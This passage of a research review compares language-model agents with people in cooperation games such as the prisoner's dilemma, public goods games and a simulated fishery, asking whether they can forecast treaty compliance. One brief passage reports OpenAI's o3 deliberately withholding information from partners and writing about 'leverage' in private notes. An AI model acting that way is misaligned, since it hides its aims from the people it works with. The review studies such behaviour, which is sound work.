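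The same reservation applies to the comparison with people. Affonso compares the models' cooperation rates with a human average of 37%. Opus 4.6 is about 35 percentage points above that average, and GPT-5 Nano is about 35 below. But the human average is for games played once, while the models mostly played ten rounds. The models' rates are also averages over ten different games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. The others include three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, and a restaurant bill that diners split equally.

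People tend to cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again, so the human baseline for a ten-round game is probably above 37%. If so, the Claude models' bias is smaller than a comparison with 37% suggests, and GPT-5 Nano's negative bias is larger. The direction of the bias is fairly certain for the most extreme models, because a model that cooperates 1.5% of the time is below almost any human group. Affonso's data are not enough to tell whether a model like GPT-4.1 Mini, at 38.5%, is more or less cooperative than people.

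### The last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so the last round, with no retaliation to fear, is a useful test. The models fall into three groups:

- Claude Opus 4.6 started at 100% cooperation and was still at 57% in round ten. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were similar.
- Gemini 3 Pro started at 87% and was at 54% in round nine, then defected in every single game in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero.
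- GPT-5 Nano never rose above 3% in any round.

People usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, a bias of +37 to +47 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 10 to 20 points less than people. This comparison is fairer than the one with the 37% average because the human and model rates both come from repeated games with a known end, although the model rates still mix several kinds of game. The bias of Opus 4.6 may be even larger in games where the other player has cooperated throughout, because its 57% includes games against scripted defectors, and it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection.

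The groups don't match developers exactly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like the Gemini models, with cooperation dropping from 47% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten. Cooperation fell from 61% to 32% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but didn't fall in its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

Affonso thinks the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, since their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even at the end of the game. Affonso's design can't rule out that they instead fail to apply backward induction to cooperation. The difference matters for forecasts because a model that overlooks the last round might behave differently if the prompt pointed it out, whereas a model that values cooperation presumably wouldn't.

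The best evidence here on how people play when they know which round is the last comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Participants played the whole repeated game several times with different partners. They gradually learned to cooperate with a cooperative partner up to some round and defect from then on, and they started defecting earlier as they gained experience. In most versions of the game, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon became low.

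Gemini 3 Pro therefore ends the game more like experienced people than Claude does. But experienced people begin to defect before the final round, because they expect their partners to do the same. A language-model agent can't learn this from experience unless the researcher puts earlier games in the prompt.

This could change the forecast for the five governments' pact. Suppose the pact expires after ten years and the prompt gives the expiry date. Agents that played like Gemini 3 Pro might keep it fairly well for nine years and then all cheat in the tenth, while agents that played like Opus 4.6 would mostly keep it to the end. An analyst who stopped both simulations after year eight would see little difference between them.

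### Partners who stay and partners who change

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) avoided several of these mismatches by copying an earlier experiment with people. That experiment, reported in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), recruited 188 people in Brussels to play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The participants didn't know how many rounds there would be. A lone defector earned 4 points, two cooperators 3 each, two defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator nothing. Ninety-two participants kept the same partner throughout, and 96 got a new partner every round.

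With a fixed partner, even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate as long as the game is likely to continue. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 extra point, but if the partner then stops cooperating, the player earns 1 point instead of 3 in each later round. When partners change every round, a cheated player can't retaliate. Each round is then close to a game played once, and cooperation mainly reflects generosity, or a hope that others will be generous.

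People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. With fixed partners, about a third of the players spent most of the game in mutual cooperation, another third in mutual defection, and the rest in a mixture. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that players used roughly the first 25 rounds to try things out, so the ten-round games in most model studies end when people would still be learning.

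Gao and Raffo gave the game to five small open-weight models. They called the options blue and yellow, didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. The percentages below are for three of the models.

| Player | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |
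| Gemma 7B (Google) | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE (Microsoft) | 28% | 50% |

With changing partners, Qwen cooperated 72 points more than people, Gemma 60 points more and Phi 22 points more. With a fixed partner, Qwen cooperated 44 points more than people and Gemma 37 points more, but Phi cooperated 28 points less. The other two models, Falcon 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more than people overall in both conditions.

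The models' response to a change of partners matters at least as much as their average cooperation rates. People cooperated 28 percentage points less when partners changed. Gemma's cooperation fell by 5 points, the most of any model, and Phi and Llama cooperated more with strangers than with a fixed partner. A forecaster could subtract 44 points from Qwen's rate to match people with fixed partners, but the corrected model would still predict 56% cooperation among strangers, about twice the real figure. A simulation built on these models would probably show no effect of inspections or longer-lasting relationships on how well firms behave.

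The models' experiment differed from the human one. People with changing partners played other people, most of whom defected. In the models' version, an agent with a memory played against an agent without one, and Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which is only possible if neither side ever defected. Its 100% cooperation rate therefore doesn't show how it would have responded to a defection, and it might have cooperated less with strangers who defected. The people saw only the previous round, whereas the models saw the whole history when they had a fixed partner. Gao and Raffo also didn't repeat the runs, so the rates for a variable model like Phi are uncertain. The models are also small and well behind the best available in October 2026.

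Still, chance is an unlikely explanation when a model cooperates in all 100 rounds under instructions to maximise its own points. The disguised options also make it less likely that the models were repeating what textbooks say about the prisoner's dilemma, though the payoffs alone may be enough to identify the game. All these experiments involve pairs or small groups, and a later section covers a larger test in which people and models played on a network.

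### What "nicer than people" can mean

The claim of prosocial bias is well supported for the ChatGPT of 2023 in the opening round of a short game, but it doesn't extend to language models in general. Affonso's 25 models cooperate 39% of the time on average, almost the same as the human 37%, with 14 models above the human figure and 11 below it. The close average doesn't help a forecaster, who usually runs a simulation on one model and gets that model's full error.

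A single model can cooperate more than people in one situation and less in another. Phi was too selfish with a fixed partner and too generous with strangers. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, far above the 45% that Mei and colleagues found for people in a five-round game, but it cooperated less than people do in the last round. People usually cooperate more after an opponent cooperates than after an opponent defects, but Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the exception in Fontana and colleagues' study, did the reverse. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22% after an opponent defected.

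Correcting for the bias therefore requires measuring it on the exact model version that runs the simulation, with a partner arrangement and time limit like those in the forecast, and measuring it again after every upgrade. If an analyst tested the five governments' pact on GPT-4o Mini and then on GPT-5 Mini, the pact could appear to go from fragile to hopeless even though nothing about the governments had changed.

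## Public goods games: models that give and reasoning models that free-ride

In several public goods experiments from 2025, models that reason before answering contributed far less than models that answer straight away. An analyst simulating a climate agreement could therefore get opposite forecasts from two models made by the same company. In Affonso's games, however, reasoning mode made almost no difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated.

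### Four pairs of models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used an all-or-nothing public goods game. Each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off and the group as a whole 100 points better off.

They compared four models without reasoning to four counterparts with reasoning, in this game and several others. Each model played a one-round version of each game 100 times. In the table, the first figure is for the model without reasoning.

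| Models | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 (OpenAI) | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking (Google) | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| People | 28% | about 37% | about 50% of endowment |

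Li and Shirado did not test people, so the last row repeats the averages given earlier. The public goods figure is the least comparable, because it comes from the first round of longer games in which people could contribute part of their money.

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but this sometimes brought a model's behavior closer to that of people. In the dictator game, the models without reasoning gave 13 to 22 percentage points more than people do, while three of the four reasoning models came within 4 points of the human average. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 58 points more than people do, and o1 cooperated 21 points less. Claude stayed about 60 points above people with or without reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 was 34 points below them even without it.

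Li and Shirado also measured how often models punished, again without a human baseline. In one test, the model was told that it had shared its points but its partner hadn't, and that it could give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and o1 4%. When the victim was somebody else, GPT-4o punished the culprit 98% of the time and o1 59%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less often than its counterpart, but DeepSeek's punished on behalf of others slightly more often (100% against 95%). Reasoning therefore affects punishment less consistently than it affects giving.

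### Groups that mix the two

To see what happens over time, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every combination, for ten rounds without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout. A group that cooperated fully would finish with 4,000 points more than it started with. On average, the all-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups gained 740.

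In groups with two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95% and o1's at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, and the group's rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

Neither kind of uniform group reproduces the human decline from about 50% to 15%. The evenly mixed group starts near the human level, at 57.5%, but doesn't fall far enough. Other models also miss the decline. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning off cooperated in at least 99.5% of public goods decisions, even with 80 rounds of history in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout went from 100% with no history to 70% with 80 rounds, so part of any decline in a simulation may depend on how much history the researcher includes in the prompt.

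### Choosing whether to have sanctions

Governments can often choose whether to accept a treaty's sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven copies of a model a similar choice in each of 15 rounds. Each agent first joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

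The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, so this study has a human baseline, but the human shares in the table below come only from the final rounds. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | near 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
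| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the groups into four types. The four models without reasoning reached and sustained high contributions. Contributions among o1-mini agents collapsed towards zero as the agents left the group with sanctions. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini settled on a fixed contribution of about ten tokens and hardly reacted to anything. In the fourth type, o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and defecting, but each had only one run.

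The paper presents the models without reasoning as cooperative because they gave more than the reasoning models, but only Llama gave as much as people did. GPT-4o contributed 23 percentage points less of its endowment than people did, and o1-mini 65 points less. GPT-4o had looked far more generous than people in Li and Shirado's single-round game, so the direction of its bias changed with the game.

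The models also enforced cooperation differently. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o gave practically no punishments at all. (A later section covers models whose punishments made contributions fall.)

### Does reasoning cause the free-riding?

The obvious explanation is that reasoning lets a model find the dominant strategy, the choice that earns a player more whatever the others do. A model that answers at once may contribute because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A model that works through the payoffs will calculate that it loses 50 points by contributing.

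The cleanest tests vary reasoning within a single model, so that its training stays the same. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 58%. But switching on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its rate by only 6 points. Affonso also found little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

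The explanation is also incomplete, because working through the payoffs favours keeping the points only if the player is selfish. A player who values everyone's points equally should contribute. Li and Shirado's prompt didn't say which goal to pursue. In one trial, GPT-4o's final reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the model had supplied the selfish goal itself. Li and Shirado suggest, but don't test, that this tendency comes from the history of reasoning techniques, some of which researchers first developed to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

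Two results count against the idea that deliberation alone explains free-riding. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This evidence is weak, since the highest setting was run only once and the threat of punishment can make contributing the self-interested choice. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o and Llama, which are not reasoning models, contributed most of their tokens even though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts asked every agent to write out its reasoning before deciding.

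The main alternative explanation is that the models were trained differently. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, and Li and Shirado can only assume that the two share the same foundations. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. More recent evidence also supports this explanation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. Gemini did so even with reasoning off and instructions to give no explanation. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning, including those that answer immediately.

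Another reason could be that Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points. Defection then shows that a model follows instructions, but is weak evidence of what it would do without them. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, contributed about 20% of the time in their public goods game, compared with 96% in Li and Shirado's, although contributors get back half of what they put in in both games. Tewolde and colleagues both gave GPT-4o a selfish goal and asked it to reason, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two instructions, but it does show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. A researcher who tells five simulated governments to "maximise your national interest" may get defection from models that would otherwise have kept the pact.

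A model might also defect because it has misread the rules. Tewolde and colleagues found almost no mention of confusion in the models' reasoning, but a model that misreads a rule is unlikely to mention it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a better check, the harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but has payoffs that make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player whatever the other does. Three reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost every time. Three earlier models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did not. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain defection by recent reasoning models, but it may explain some behaviour of the older ones, including some of their apparent generosity.

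Reasoning alone can reduce cooperation, as it did in GPT-4o, but whether it does seems to depend on the model's training and the goal in the prompt. "Reasoning models free-ride" is therefore too broad a rule for correcting a forecast.

### What brings cooperation back

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games to see what would get the same models to cooperate. They tried four mechanisms, each of which can in theory make full cooperation rational for selfish players:

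- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see what a new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose rules everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

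The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After users switch |
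|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The study by Tewolde and colleagues has no human baseline. The closest human experiment they could find used a different game. In that experiment, people gave more when help passed along a chain of strangers than when it was returned to the helper, whereas models did much better with a fixed partner. If people and models really differ in this way, a simulation built on these models would underestimate how much reputation matters among governments that rarely deal with each other twice.

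Contracts worked best, but the program enforced them automatically. No court can reliably make one government pay another for breaking a treaty, so the simulated result is evidence about real pacts only to the extent that someone can guarantee the payments.

### Overfishing by mistake

Simulated agents can also ruin a common resource without being selfish. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. The group can take 50 tons a month forever. Over a year that gives each agent 120 tons, whereas emptying the lake in the first month gives each only 20.

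In this and two similar scenarios, most of the models usually exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, making it last the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. There is no human baseline, so we don't know whether a group of people would have done better.

A collapse alone doesn't show whether agents overfished because they wanted more than their share or because they couldn't work out how much fishing the lake could sustain. Piatti and colleagues gave the models separate test problems and found that those better at choosing a sustainable catch also survived longer. That is only a correlation, and stronger models tend to do better on most tasks. In a more direct test, they added a line to each agent's memory stating how much each could take before the stock would shrink if everyone did the same. The incentives stayed the same, but the resource lasted four months longer on average.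 The line may have worked partly as an appeal to conscience, since it could prompt an agent to think about what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gave agents the number that many models had failed to calculate.

When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates deliberate withholding from incompetence, using a task where agents lose nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 held information back and wrote about "leverage" in its private notes. GPT-4.1 mini almost never withheld help on purpose, but did badly because it wasn't good enough at the task.

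Upgrading the model should reduce overfishing caused by mistakes, because models are getting better at arithmetic and today's are much stronger than those of 2024. But an upgrade may only make agents that overfish out of self-interest more effective at it.

### The right direction, the wrong size

Policymakers often care more about what would raise cooperation than about its level. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents running on GPT-4o mini respond as people do to three changes in a public goods game, using published human results for comparison.

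The first change was the name of the game. People contributed 60% of their money when it was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when it was called the "Taxation Game". The agents' averages were further apart, and in the opening round of a longer version they contributed 75% and 30%, a gap of 45 points compared with 20 among people. The second change was to make contributions public, which raised them by 6 points among people and by about 25 among agents, from 35% to 60%. The third was to give players unequal amounts of money. Among both agents and people, only the richest players contributed clearly less than when everyone had the same amount.

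The agents got the direction right each time but exaggerated the first two effects. The samples were small, with five simulations in each condition for the second change. The setup may also have inflated that result, because the agents contributed in turn and, in the public version, could hear what earlier players had given before deciding. But de Melo and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size of the partner's strategy was 0.96 for Claude 3.5, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for people. Part of that gap probably reflects how little the models' choices otherwise varied, since any change in the situation then accounts for more of the variation.

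Sreedhar and colleagues argue that simulations can still help policymakers by showing which policies work, even if they don't show how well. That is reasonable for a first list of ideas, but most decisions also depend on the size of the effect. Suppose a public register of each country's emissions is worth its cost only if it raises compliance by at least 10 points. The agents' 25-point increase would justify the register even though the 6-point increase in humans is too small.

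The simulation can even rank policies in the wrong order, because the agents exaggerated some effects more than others. They inflated the effect of the name about 2.3 times and the effect of publicity about 4 times. If a third policy really raised contributions by 10 points and the agents inflated its effect 2.3 times, it would appear to raise them by 23. The simulation would then rank it below publicity, although its real effect is larger.

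## Two tests of whole simulated populations against human data

Most of the comparisons so far are between a model's average and a human average. Two studies from 2026 compare whole populations by looking at how cooperation changes from round to round, how much individuals differ, and how they respond to each other. One tested twelve models in several kinds of game. The other recreated an experiment in which 1,229 Spanish students played the prisoner's dilemma on a network.

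### What counts as a match

The first study is SILICA, the benchmark for which Bin Tareaf collected many of the human averages given earlier. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf had twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, three games about dividing money, a number-picking game, and a game in which agents must settle on a shared name. The study consisted of 9,115 runs.

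*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that when a comparison of two groups finds no statistically significant difference, any difference may be tiny, or there may be too few data to detect a large one. Researchers often mistakenly conclude from such a result that the groups behave alike. If that inference were valid, a researcher could make almost any model "match" people by running it only a few times.

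An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researcher first picks a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The next step is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for this difference:

difference = simulated mean − human mean

The model matches people only if the whole interval lies between −margin and +margin.

For public goods contributions, Bin Tareaf set the margin at 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B contributed an average of 55% of its endowment in round one, with a standard deviation of 10 points over 30 runs. People contribute about 50%. The interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points, which is within the margin, so the model passes. With three runs and the same spread, the interval would run from about −12 to 22 points and the model would fail, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

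Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the margin in advance. Bin Tareaf published the margins about three hours before the first recorded run, which makes it less likely that the results influenced them. Even so, a model can pass despite a sizeable error. Qwen2.5 7B contributed 40%, ten percentage points less than people, and passed at the edge of the margin. The test also treats the human average as exact, although it varies between experiments.

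### Similar openings, different endings

The table shows four of the results. R1-Distill, the only model in the study specially trained to reason, completed too few public goods runs for its results to count.

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
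| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 83% | 53% | 79% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73% | – | – | 20% |

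Eight of the eleven models matched people in the first round of the public goods game, but none did in the last, so a test of the first round alone would have approved most of them. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only Qwen3 32B contributed less. Averaged over the eleven models, the bias grew from about +7 points in round one to +59 in round ten.

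Part of the reason may be that each group consisted of four copies of one model. When all four contribute 50% in the first round, there is no free rider to set off the decline seen among people. That could explain why Qwen3 14B was still giving half its points in round ten, but not why Gemma 2's contributions rose from 50% to 99%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated more often than the human range of 20 to 50%, and the other two hardly cooperated at all. People who keep the same partner can also exceed that range, as the Brussels participants did with 56%. R1-Distill's error may therefore be smaller than it looks, but five models cooperated in every round of every run. A much simpler program, which tends to repeat actions that scored well before, cooperated in 42% of rounds and so matched human behavior better than all twelve models.

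The models aren't consistently generous or selfish either. Qwen3 4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game. Gemma 2 always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but offered only 22% in the ultimatum game, little more than half the human average. Using Qwen3 4B's bias in the prisoner's dilemma to correct its public goods contributions would make the error larger.

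Larger models do not reliably behave more like people. In the number-picking game, the Qwen3 models became steadily more human-like with size. But their final public goods contributions fell from 100% in the two smallest models to 50% in the next largest and 0% in the largest, which is below the human level of 15%.

### Why punishment backfired

People contribute more when they can punish each other. In four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, the option to punish lowered final contributions, in one case by 53% of the endowment. This is worse than the exaggeration Sreedhar and colleagues found, because their agents responded in the right direction. An analyst who used one of these four models to decide whether a climate treaty needs sanctions would conclude that sanctions reduce compliance.

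The agents punished often. They typically spent 2.5 points each per round on punishment, and each point spent removes 3 from another agent. On average, an agent therefore lost 10 points a round, 2.5 by punishing and 7.5 by being punished. Full cooperation is worth only 12 points a round more than no cooperation, so this much punishment would use up most of the gain.

Bin Tareaf argues that the agents understand punishment well enough to use it, but that groups of agents respond to it in the opposite way from groups of people. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Two models, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B, never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Causation could partly run the other way, though, because falling contributions give agents more reason to punish.

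Many of the models also had little room to increase their contributions. Without punishment, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 already contributed nearly everything, while people contribute about 15% by the last round.

### The same game with a different prompt

Bin Tareaf also changed the prompts one detail at a time. Changes that only presented the same information differently, such as telling the history of the game as a story instead of in a table, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

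People respond to content too, as they did when an experimenter called the same game "Teamwork" or "Taxation", so some sensitivity to content is realistic. But a self-interested persona cut cooperation from 100% to zero in both Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step cut it by 99 points. With effects this large, the researcher who writes the prompt has largely decided the result. (A later section considers personas as a way of correcting the bias.)

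Sensitivity to prompt layout is harder to excuse. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, cooperation fell by 40 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 58 for Qwen3 14B. Qwen3 14B dropped from 85% to about 27%, which is within the human range, so a researcher who happened to use that order could have reported that it cooperates about as much as people do.

Using each order half the time would average about 56%, the same as the Brussels participants' rate with fixed partners. This match would also be a coincidence, since the model doesn't cooperate at that rate in either order. An analyst simulating the five governments' pact should therefore run the simulation once with "keep the pact" listed first and once with "leave the pact" first, and report both results.

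### Remembered results and calculated ones

Zhou and colleagues found that models can often name the experiment they are in. A model trained on text about an experiment might reproduce the published result without responding to the payoffs. It would do well in tests against human data but be useless for forecasting cooperation under a new treaty, which has no published result to reproduce.

Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer the best choice. In the usual ultimatum game over 100 points, people tend to refuse offers below about a third. In the changed version, responders who refuse get 40 points instead of nothing, so they should refuse any offer below 40. A responder following the remembered human rule would differ only by accepting offers between about 30 and 40.

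Models acting as proposers rarely made offers in that range, so Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same nine offers, twenty times each. The table compares two of the models with both rules.

| Offer | More profitable choice | Remembered human rule | R1-Distill | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25, 30 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 33, 37 | refuse | accept | refuse | accept |
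| 40 | no difference | accept | accept | accept |
| 45, 50 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve models to place the boundary correctly. Qwen3 32B had no clear boundary in the usual game. In the changed game it had one, but at the human level, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Bin Tareaf regards this as a remembered boundary. The model may instead have calculated incompletely, since its behavior did change with the new payoffs, but it would be a coincidence for that mistake to match the human boundary.

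Other models seemed not to respond to the situation at all. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly everything in the usual game, where refusing earns nothing. Overall refusal rates can hide such failures because refusing earns more than accepting for six of the nine offers in the changed game, so a model that refuses everything can look as if it is following the payoffs.

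Bin Tareaf also changed the ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. The payoffs don't reward defecting, so the most likely source is the textbook account of the usual game, which ends in defection. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round of Affonso's games might have the same source, and changing the payoffs there in the same way would help test this.

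Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli simulated the naming game, in which randomly paired agents propose names until the whole population agrees on one. Barrie and Törnberg objected that populations of agents could appear to develop such conventions simply by reproducing experiments in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agreed that contamination is an important problem but maintained that it doesn't explain their main findings.

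Bin Tareaf's results support a position in between. With each of six models, the agents agreed on a name almost at once, and in the five with detailed records, all of the first twenty pairs chose the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that this was recall, but every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, the agents in those five still agreed on a single name, but took 75 to 129 interactions to do so. The agents did negotiate, but a shared preference for one name helped them agree. Five copies of a model playing five governments could likewise all sign a pact with very little bargaining because they share a preference.

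All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning training helps a model respond to the actual payoffs, but it is only one model and completed only part of the study. Bin Tareaf concludes that researchers can use populations of these agents to form hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it develops or what effect an institution will have.

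### A dilemma with 625 positions

The second study used much richer human data, from *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). In that experiment, 625 students aged 17 and 18 played on a virtual grid with four neighbours each, and another 604 played on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

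In each round, each student chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 points from every neighbour who cooperated, and a defector earned 10. Nobody earned anything from a neighbour who defected. Cooperating was therefore less risky than in the standard game, because a cooperator facing a defector earned no less than a defector would have.

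The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time. With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to around 30%. The shape of the network had almost no effect on cooperation.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the experiment with language models, using the same networks and payoffs. They called the options green and brown and told the agents that their neighbours were human, which they report had a substantial effect on behaviour. They first tried nine open-weight models on the grid, then used Llama 4 for the main analysis because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the students'.

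The table shows how often the players cooperated on average. The standard deviations measure the dispersion in individuals' shares of cooperative rounds.

| Condition | Students: average | Llama 4: average | Students: standard deviation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
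| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

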